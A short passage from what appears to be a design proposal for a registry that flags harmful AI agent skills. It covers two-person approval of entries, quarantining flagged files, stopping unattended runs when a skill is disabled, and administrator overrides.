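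Two people at the registry should have to approve each entry, and the entry should give a reason users can read. The host program should move a flagged skill's files aside rather than delete them, so investigators can examine them. If the host program disables a skill during an unattended run, it should stop the run, because the agent would otherwise continue without instructions its operator expects it to follow. Administrators should be able to overrule an entry after reading the files, since they may know that a flagged skill is harmless in their company.
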